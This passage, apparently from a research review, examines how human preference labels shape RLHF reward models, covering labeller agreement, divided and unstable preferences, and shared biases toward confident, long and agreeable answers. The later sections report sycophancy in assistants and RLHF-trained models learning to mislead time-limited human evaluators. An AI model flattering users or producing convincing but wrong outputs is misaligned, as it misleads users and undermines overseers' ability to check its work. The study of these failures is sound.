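Anthropic's figure is the lowest, but it doesn't measure agreement between labellers, and it comes from only about 320 pairs. Bai's team suspected that these pairs were unrepresentative, because the team's reward model also did several points worse on them. The team chose not to select workers for agreement. Instead, it spot-checked workers' writing and let them apply their own ideas of helpfulness and harm, hoping that variety and numbers would make up for looser checking.

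Screening labellers seems to improve agreement less than one might expect. *HREF*'s labellers had to get nine out of ten easy pairs right to qualify, but they agreed only two-thirds of the time. InstructGPT's training labellers had passed a screening test, but they agreed less often than the second group, which had not. The two groups may have judged different comparisons, though.

Agreement depends at least as much on which answers are compared as on who compares them. In Stiennon's project, agreement was about 85% when the best labellers compared a model's summary with a human-written one, and about 65% when the weakest labellers compared two summaries from the same trained policy. Pairs of the second kind are on-policy, so the labels that best match a policy's current output may also be the least reliable.

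### Correcting for chance

A raw agreement rate can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two people each flag 10% of answers as harmful, at random. They agree on 82% of answers ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$) without reading any of them. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two people agreed on 86% of answers, their kappa would be only 0.22. When labellers compare two answers in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so an agreement rate of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46 and 63% gives 0.26.

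Many labellers also record how much better an answer is. For these graded labels, researchers often use a weighted kappa. They divide the average squared distance between two people's labels by the average expected by chance, then subtract the result from 1. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, two collections in which several people labelled each pair. The average squared distance was therefore 73% of the chance level in MultiPref and 61% in HelpSteer2. Weighted and unweighted kappas measure different things, so these figures don't convert into agreement rates.

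Neither measure shows whether labels are correct. If every labeller preferred the more assertive answer, agreement would be perfect even where that answer was false.

### How accurate can a reward model be?

Disagreement limits the accuracy a reward model can reach when developers test it on individual labels. Suppose that on every pair, each labeller independently picks the majority's answer 84% of the time. Two labellers agree when both pick that answer or neither does:

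$$0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$$

A reward model that always picks the majority's answer would still match a single new label only 84% of the time, and no reward model can be expected to do better.

The limit is lower if some pairs are harder than others. At the extreme, labellers might be unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. They would still agree 73% of the time, because they would agree by chance on half of the split pairs. A reward model could do no better than chance on the split pairs, so its best possible accuracy would also be 73%. Every other mix of easy and hard pairs with the same agreement rate puts the limit between 73% and 84%. A reward model that is 72% accurate could therefore be close to its limit or well below it, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

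### Mistakes that average out

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the Bradley–Terry model's assumption of a single underlying score can be harmless. Suppose each judgement of an answer equals the answer's average value across people plus a random error, and the errors on different answers are independent and follow the same distribution, such as a bell curve. Then, with enough comparisons, the reward model ranks the answers by their average value.

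Some of Stiennon's results fit this account closely. A single label matched a researcher's choice 72% of the time, and the most common label among three people matched it 77% of the time. Independent mistakes would produce nearly the same improvement. If labellers and researchers each pick the better summary 83% of the time, a majority of three labellers picks it 92% of the time and agrees with a researcher 78% of the time. Low-confidence labels still improved the reward model, and leaving out the workers with the lowest agreement didn't help.

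Similarly, in Anthropic's project, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it had learned from the crowdworkers' judgements. We would expect this if training averages out individual mistakes.

Discussion also reduced disagreement. Stiennon's team found that researchers agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, compared with 73% in general. Someone who had missed an error in a summary would probably change their mind when a colleague pointed it out. But colleagues may also defer to one another or adopt a common rule on a matter of taste.

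The improvement from three labels doesn't rule out real differences in preference either. If 83% of people truly prefer one summary and 17% truly prefer the other, a vote among three randomly chosen people will pick the majority's choice more often than one person would, just as it would if the 17% were mistakes.

### Pairs that divide people

Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement reflects differences between people. In MultiPref, four people labelled each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored the helpfulness of the answers in about 12,000 pairs, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences between scores. They called a pair diverging if people preferred different answers and at least one person's preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of all MultiPref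 pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one person considered the first answer significantly better and at least one considered the second significantly better.

These percentages alone are not evidence against mistakes as the cause. If four labellers each pick the better answer 84% of the time, at least one of them dissents on half of all pairs ($1 - 0.84^4 - 0.16^4$). The argument depends on why the labellers disagreed, which the researchers studied by hand. They drew up a list of ten causes from 100 pairs with disagreement in each collection. Three researchers then coded 50 more such pairs from each, allowing several causes per pair.

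| Type | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
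| Errors | Invented facts, broken output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discussed the considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One answer described the program, while the other displayed its command prompt and waited. Sensible people could disagree about which answer is better in either pair.

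Still, the researchers assigned these causes themselves, and a pair can differ in length without length being the reason for the disagreement. The coders didn't always agree, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58 for the full set of causes. Errors contributed to almost a quarter of the HelpSteer2 cases, and people can miss errors. The coding is good evidence that many disagreements could be matters of taste, but it can't show that the labellers would have made the same choices again.

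### When more than one answer is acceptable

A forced choice can also produce disagreement between people who would be happy with either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge each answer separately as acceptable or unacceptable. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts, and on 79% of the prompts a majority approved at least two answers. A training method that keeps only the winner would discard the other acceptable answers. For example, a model asked when Malaysia became independent could answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

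The 79% figure is weak evidence that participants had reasons for accepting several answers. They approved 65% of all the answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two answers with majority approval. Their written explanations are better evidence, because some participants cited local customs or practical needs.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Most of the prompts were deliberately borderline, such as one asking which objects academic literature most often documents in self-harm. Raters' traits, such as education, politics and experience of online abuse, explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, and 6.9% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits.

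Li and colleagues regard this as evidence of systematic disagreement. They point out that personal traits could never explain much of the variation, because most of it was between prompts. So the traits have some influence, but the study can't show how much of the remaining disagreement reflects stable opinions, because nobody rated the same prompt twice.

### Decisive scores for divided pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give two answers nearly equal scores when people are evenly divided about which is better. Zhang's team found that ordinary reward models don't do this. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness scores, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when people agreed which was better, and 0.86 apart when most people called it a tie. When people strongly preferred opposite answers, the average gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement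 than to the gap for ties. Training on every label instead of the majority's choice didn't solve the problem.

A policy trained on such scores learns one side's taste as firmly as it learns to avoid obvious mistakes. Evaluation can also favour one side. An AI judge picked a winner in 74% of MultiPref's divided pairs, about as often as in pairs where people agreed. Of the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing. The judge favoured complying in all 21, so a model whose developer wanted it to refuse any request that someone found unsafe would lose points for refusing.

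Zhang and colleagues propose reward models that predict a spread of scores for each answer, with a wide spread indicating that people disagree. These models were about as accurate as ordinary ones. They were somewhat better at recognising pairs of answers that people disagreed on, but still far from reliable. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.58 to 0.65, while ordinary reward models scored 0.40 to 0.49.

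### What one score learns from a divided population

Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what an ordinary reward model learns when people's preferences differ. They call anything that affects a label but is invisible to the reward model hidden context. The labeller's identity is one example. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers, the Bradley–Terry loss ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers:

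$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \text{average over other answers } b \text{ of } P(a \succ b)$$

Suppose people rank a short, a medium and a long answer to the necklace question. 60% like the short one best, then the medium, then the long. The other 40% like the medium one best, then the long, then the short.

| Answer | Beats the short | Beats the medium | Beats the long | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
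| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | 0 |

Most people prefer the short answer to either alternative, but the medium answer gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to the long one. The fitted scores imply that 58% of people would choose the medium answer over the short one, but only 40% would. Without the long answer in the comparison, the short answer would have scored 0.41 higher than the medium one. Which of two answers scores higher can therefore depend on a third answer that nobody ranks first. It is debatable whether the compromise is better than the majority's favourite, but developers partly decide this, without knowing it, when they choose which answers to compare.

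The labels also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. Suppose the information is a slight nuisance to 80% of users, worth −1 to each of them, and worth 20 to each of the others. Including it makes users better off by an average of $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 20 = 3.2$. But 80% of the labels favour leaving it out, so the reward model scores the answer without it higher by $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4.

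If the information is instead worth only 2 to the low-income users, its average value is −0.4, and leaving it out is better on average. The labels are exactly the same in both cases, so collecting more comparisons cannot fix the problem. Siththaranjan's team prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover average value from comparisons alone.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that when all the labels come from one person whose choices are a little random, the Bradley–Terry model can infer how strongly that person feels from how consistently they choose. It isn't obvious that this still works when each label may come from a different person, because a group whose members are all undecided can produce the same labels as a group split between opposing preferences.

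Labels can also conflict because labellers were given different instructions. Anthropic's workers judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on both sets of labels and tested it on prompts written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. It scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A reward model trained only on the harmfulness labels did so 4% of the time, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

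### Answers without a settled preference

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, some people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over several months. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some preference labels likewise reflect no real opinion, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine people's judgements.

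They distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude has no preference behind it. A constructed preference is one that people make up on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. A measurement artefact comes from a confusing task or careless reading. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across wordings. The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are mostly concerned about judgements of value, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

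Testing this requires the same person to judge the same thing more than once, which few preference datasets include. Ghafouri's team used PluriHarms and PRISM. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to chat with language models. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. The slider captured how strongly people felt, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledged that it also made each person's scores noisier.

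Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of similar items scored by the same person and counted a conflict when the scores differed by at least 15 points. A program rated how similar the prompts were, with 1 meaning identical. In PRISM, they required a similarity of at least 0.9 and found 136 conflicts in 683 pairs (20%). PluriHarms had no repeated prompts, so they lowered the threshold to 0.7 and found 240 conflicts in 673 pairs (36%).

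Neither percentage cleanly measures how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 PRISM conflicts, 135 involved identical prompts, but only 65 also involved identical answers. In the others, people may have liked one answer more. The paper also reports that the median PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs, but that figure seems to come from a much larger pool of pairs matched by prompt alone, where different scores would often be reasonable.

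### "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100

For a stricter test, the researchers kept only the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were the same. One participant scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

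These cases show that people sometimes score identical text very differently, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The categories also depend on judgement. The researchers classed all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, largely because they could think of no plausible preference about such exchanges.

PRISM's design suggests other explanations for some of the cases. After the first turn of a conversation, participants saw two answers sampled from the same model, and short answers can easily be identical. Several of the published examples, such as thanks for advice, come from the middle of a conversation, so the participant may have scored both copies on one screen. In four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper, one score is exactly 50, the middle of the scale. Participants couldn't see the numbers, so these participants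 may never have moved the slider.

The PluriHarms evidence comes from seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged three of the pairs equivalent in meaning and decided which prompt in each of the other four was more harmful. When people scored both prompts in an equivalent pair, their two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

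That reversal is hard to defend, but some smaller differences may be reasonable. In another supposedly equivalent pair, the first request asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", and the second asks for "detailed steps" to do so. The 36% conflict rate also includes the four pairs in which the researchers expected different scores.

### Whose harm ratings to keep

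When Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the more consistent half of labellers, the majority verdict on harm changed for 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, or 11%. They repeatedly drew groups of five labellers and took majority votes. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average rating by about 6.6 points. The paper reports larger effects from filtering out inconsistent labellers, with 18.6% of verdicts changing and average ratings shifting by about 13 points. The 18.6% seems to add the 11 prompts whose verdicts changed when only the less consistent half was used. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves' average ratings.

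The researchers measured inconsistency by grouping prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and comparing how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied in random groups of that person's ratings. But the prompts in a theme range from mild to severe, so someone who carefully separates them could look less consistent than someone who gives nearly all of them 100. This may partly explain why the "consistent" half gave higher harm ratings. Since most PluriHarms prompts are borderline, removing a random half of the labellers would probably change some verdicts too.

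One objection to the paper is that people were not paying attention. The researchers answer that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and vary with the wording and type of content. Another objection is that a richer statistical model could account for the noise. They reply that a model which treats all instability alike can't distinguish an answer that reflects no preference from one that would stay the same as long as the wording did. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in the labels developers actually train on, or whether filtering by consistency produces better reward models.

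Another difficulty is that both collections record scores, while RLHF usually relies on choices. Suppose a person's score for each answer varies randomly with a standard deviation of 15 points. If they value one answer 30 points above the other, their scores will reverse that ranking about 8% of the time, and if the true gap is 10 points, 32% of the time. Comparing the answers side by side may reduce these reversals, since a passing mood affects both scores. But choices can have problems too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a finding by Bansal and colleagues that the preferences people express through ratings often differ from those they express through rankings.

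### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Test–retest consistency, or how often labellers repeat their own choices, would be the most useful measure for separating slips from differences in taste, since people with firm tastes rarely change their answers. Suppose two labellers agree 73% of the time. If independent slips caused all the disagreement, labellers would also match their own earlier choices only 73% of the time. If they matched them 85% of the time, that would suggest a mixture of slips and differences between people. Labellers would then contradict themselves on 15% of pairs and each other on 27%, and differences between people would account for the remaining 12 points.

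A low retest figure can't separate slips from missing preferences, because both make people change their answers. Other observations could:

| Observation | Mistakes | Real differences | No settled preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person judges the pair again | Sometimes changes, usually back to the better answer | Repeats the choice | Often changes, in either direction |
| Someone points out an overlooked error | People converge | People who care about other things stay divided | People may follow whatever the hint makes salient |
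| The wording or the order of the answers changes | The majority stays the same | The split stays the same | The split may move with the wording or order |
| The form offers "no preference" | Few choose it | Few choose it | Many choose it |
| Researchers look at a person's other choices | They don't predict the dissent | They help predict it | They don't predict it |

Most projects will find a mixture of causes, and the mixture will differ between kinds of prompt. When a summary invents a fact, labellers should stop disagreeing about it once someone points out the invention. For the necklace question, labellers who like short answers should keep choosing them. When two greetings are nearly identical, their order on the screen might affect the choice more than anything else.

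Some of this evidence would be cheap to collect. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each labeller 5 to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. With 20 repeats per person, a consistency rate near 85% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which is good enough to spot someone answering at random but not to rank careful labellers. Across all 500 repeats, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points, which is precise enough to compare labellers' consistency with themselves to their agreement with each other.

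Asking labellers the same question again can't reveal whether they understand the criterion differently from one another. One labeller may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another may always take it to mean comforting. Both would answer consistently, so their disagreement would look like a difference in values even if they wanted the same things from a chatbot. To detect such differences in interpretation, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing labellers about how they read the instructions.

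## Which mistakes do labellers make in the same direction?

Labellers can agree with one another and all be wrong. If most of them mistake a confident answer for a correct one, they will make the same choice when asked again. Accuracy tests of the reward model usually miss this mistake, because they compare the model's choices with more labels from the same kind of people.

Researchers have looked for shared errors in how people react to confident tone, length and agreement with the user. A preference for typical text, which may make a model's output less varied, would be another shared error. Shared errors can do much more damage than random ones, even when they make no more labels wrong.

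### Why more labels don't help

Suppose one answer in every pair is better than the other by 1 point on the Bradley–Terry scale. Labellers who judged only quality would choose the better answer 73% of the time. The better answer sounds more confident in half of the pairs, and the worse answer sounds more confident in the other half.

Now compare two groups of labellers. The careless group ignores tone, but slips reverse about 17% of its choices at random. The biased group never slips, but it treats a confident tone as worth 1.5 points of quality. A single label from either group favours the better answer 65% of the time. The groups differ once several people label each pair and the majority decides:

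| Labels per pair | Careless group is right | Biased group is right | Biased group is right when the worse answer sounds more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% | 38% |
| 9 | 83% | 61% | 22% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 50% | 0.6% |

Adding labels cancels out the careless group's slips. In the biased group, it cancels out the occasional choices that went against the bias, so the majority vote becomes less accurate. If the bonus were only 0.5, the majority would be right on every pair with enough labels, but the scores would still be distorted.

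A reward model fitted to the careless group's labels scores the better answer higher by 0.62 instead of 1, so the gap is too small but the order is right. The biased group's labels perfectly fit a different rule, quality plus 1.5 for confidence, which scores a worse, confident answer 0.5 higher than a better, cautious one. The reward model can learn this rule even from one label per pair, because the same tone recurs across thousands of prompts, whereas random slips have nothing in common.

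Training then widens the difference. Suppose a policy starts out giving the better, cautious answer half the time and the worse, confident one half the time. With $\beta = 0.2$, the best policy under the careless group's scores gives the better answer 96% of the time, while the best policy under the biased group's scores gives it 8% of the time. This is one way a policy can overoptimise, and it can happen on almost any prompt, since a policy can sound confident about anything.

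### Confident answers

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran the best-known test of whether people reward confidence. They first asked crowdworkers to mark 900 texts for ten types of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A separate group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by four language models and by people.

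The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistency (misrepresenting something in the request) lowered it much less. But the estimate relied on the errors that crowdworkers had marked, and a later experiment found that crowdworkers missed many factual errors. People may still mind factual errors a good deal when they notice them.

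Some pairs included a text that the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers scored this text below the other one more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. They also marked it as containing more factual errors and contradicting itself more often, although neither fault depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence how they judge each type of error.

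For the later experiment, the team gave models hidden instructions to write in a particular tone and collected 1,500 new texts. One group of crowdworkers scored overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the texts were. The researchers checked a sample of 300 texts themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of texts with factual errors were as follows:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers' count | Researchers' count |
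|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, but the researchers found about twice as many errors in those texts as in the cautious ones. The crowdworkers missed errors even though they were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They also missed inconsistency, marking it in 2.6% of assertive texts, while the researchers marked it in 19.3%.

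The researchers' counts are only an estimate of the truth. They acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. If they spread the 300 texts evenly, each percentage comes from 60 texts or fewer, so chance could explain some of the difference between 12.5% and 24.6%. Chance is much less likely to explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% on the assertive texts.

Ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness and 0.53 with ratings of complexity. A correlation can't show whether a confident tone made texts seem better, good texts seemed more confident, or something else, such as useful detail, raised both ratings. The question's wording makes this harder to tell, because crowdworkers rated how "assertive and persuasive" each text was, and a text may be persuasive because it is good.

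The hidden instructions are better evidence, because the researchers chose the tone. Assertive texts got slightly higher overall scores than the baseline, and cautious texts got the lowest. But the instructions changed more than tone. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the cautious texts that weren't refusals tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The experiment is stronger evidence that people overlook errors in confident text than that they like confidence for its own sake.

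Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose texts got similar quality scores. They take this as evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality, but call it preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

### Longer answers

The crowdworkers in that study preferred longer texts, up to the length at which they became repetitive. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how such a preference affects reinforcement learning. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, using three preference datasets. Only WebGPT, a set of answers to open-ended questions, had human preference labels. Another used upvotes on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and the third used machine-generated preferences about conversations.

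Answers became longer in all three cases. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from the added length, the team grouped answers by length into 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. They also trained a policy without a reward model, using a formula that gave a higher reward the closer an answer came to a target length. AI judges then compared each policy's answers with those of the fine-tuned model it started from.

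| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost the entire gain in reward came from longer answers. One comparison suggests that RLHF did more than add length, although other win rates seem to suggest that it didn't. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight samples from the fine-tuned WebGPT model, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The policy trained for length averaged only 118 tokens and won 56%. They suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach its target. The AI judges may also be biased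 towards longer answers.

The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly, yet the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When the team rebalanced the pairs to remove the advantage for longer answers, the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so it seems to have learned little from those labels except to score longer answers higher.

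A longer answer can contain more useful information, so preferring it is a mistake only when the extra words add nothing. In one experiment, rescaling the rewards during training shortened the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 128. AI judges still preferred the shorter answers to the ordinary PPO answers 49% of the time, so in their judgement nearly half of the text had been unnecessary.

### Agreement with the user

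Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27% (in Llama 2). These models are several generations old, but the study also examined the labels used to train such systems.

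Sharma's team took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They used these features to predict which answer the labeller had chosen. They were right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

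With the other features held equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, though not always the largest. Labellers therefore modestly favoured answers that agreed with the user, but they also favoured truthful ones, at least as far as GPT-4 could recognise either quality.

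Some of that agreement was probably justified. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) took into account whether the user's claim was valid, using the Anthropic data, the public voting site Chatbot Arena and the Community Alignment dataset. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied on this measure, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A reward model that learned to favour disagreement in general would therefore discourage some appropriate agreement too.

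Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes sycophancy worse. They considered prompts that contain a false belief, and divided the policy's possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Under light optimisation, agreement becomes more common if the agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Under heavy optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make agreement more common even if corrections have the higher average reward.

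A biased reward also has less effect if the starting policy usually corrects the false belief. Suppose the reward model scores agreement 0.5 higher than correction and $\beta$ is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 12. A policy that agreed with the false belief half the time will agree 92% of the time after training, while one that agreed 1% of the time will agree only 11% of the time.

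Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score.

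They then sampled several answers from a separate fine-tuned model and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more samples made the selected answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and more truthful on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because scores measured on one model's answers predicted how selection would shift another model's answers. It also shows that the reward models favoured truthful answers on most of these prompts.

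Shapira's team proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief, and derives the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising. To apply the penalty, developers would need a program that reliably recognises such answers. If the program is unreliable, the policy could learn to endorse false beliefs in ways the program misses.

### How much comes from preference training

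Many papers blame preference training for sycophancy without checking whether it was there before. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, did check, using three families of open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The table gives sycophancy scores after supervised fine-tuning and then after preference training, with higher scores meaning more sycophantic:

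| Behaviour | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when challenged | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Flatters or spares the user when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. In OLMo 3, the largest increase in siding with the user's opinion came after preference training, when reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards added 11.7 points.

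This is strong evidence that preference labels are not the only cause of sycophancy, but weaker evidence that human labels are harmless. All three models are small, and they were trained with DPO or a related method instead of online with a reward model. Yang and colleagues point out that more advanced models, which had been through preference training, wrote much of the fine-tuning data. Sycophancy learned from labels could have reached the new models through those examples.

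Some preference labels come from AI models rather than people. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that GPT-4o judged the newly generated pairs for Tülu 3. AI judges can share people's bias towards sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a reward model fitted to an AI judge's choices rewarded sycophancy, even though the judge's written principles discouraged it.

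Yang's team also measured how strongly the training texts activated a direction inside each network that they had linked to sycophancy. In all three families, the chosen answers activated it more than the rejected ones did, so the preference data did favour sycophancy. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning, where the average activation was about as strong in two of the families and somewhat weaker in OLMo 3.

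### When users supply the ratings

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering and agreeable. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In a follow-up post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such ratings can favour more agreeable answers. The company believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

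OpenAI's usual tests had not caught the problem, and the users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so it is unknown exactly how much the ratings contributed to the problem. Shapira and colleagues cite the company's account as an example of giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

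Unlike a hired labeller, a user who rates a reply also wrote the prompt. If the prompt contains a mistaken belief, the person judging the answer holds that belief. Shapira's team conjectures that reward models trained on users' ratings will be more sycophantic than those trained on strangers' judgements, but has not tested this. A direct test would have both the person who wrote the prompt and a stranger compare the same two answers. InstructGPT's labellers mostly judged replies to other people's requests, while PRISM's participants judged replies to their own.

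### Errors that survive a check

Labellers may do better when they only have to decide whether an answer is correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people on this under time limits in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

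For the reading task, the team tried one reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for a problem. They chose this stand-in for human labels because students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

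| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after RLHF, yet people approved them more often. The last two columns show false-positive rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Evaluators tried at least as hard on the outputs written after RLHF, using the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spending slightly longer on the programs.

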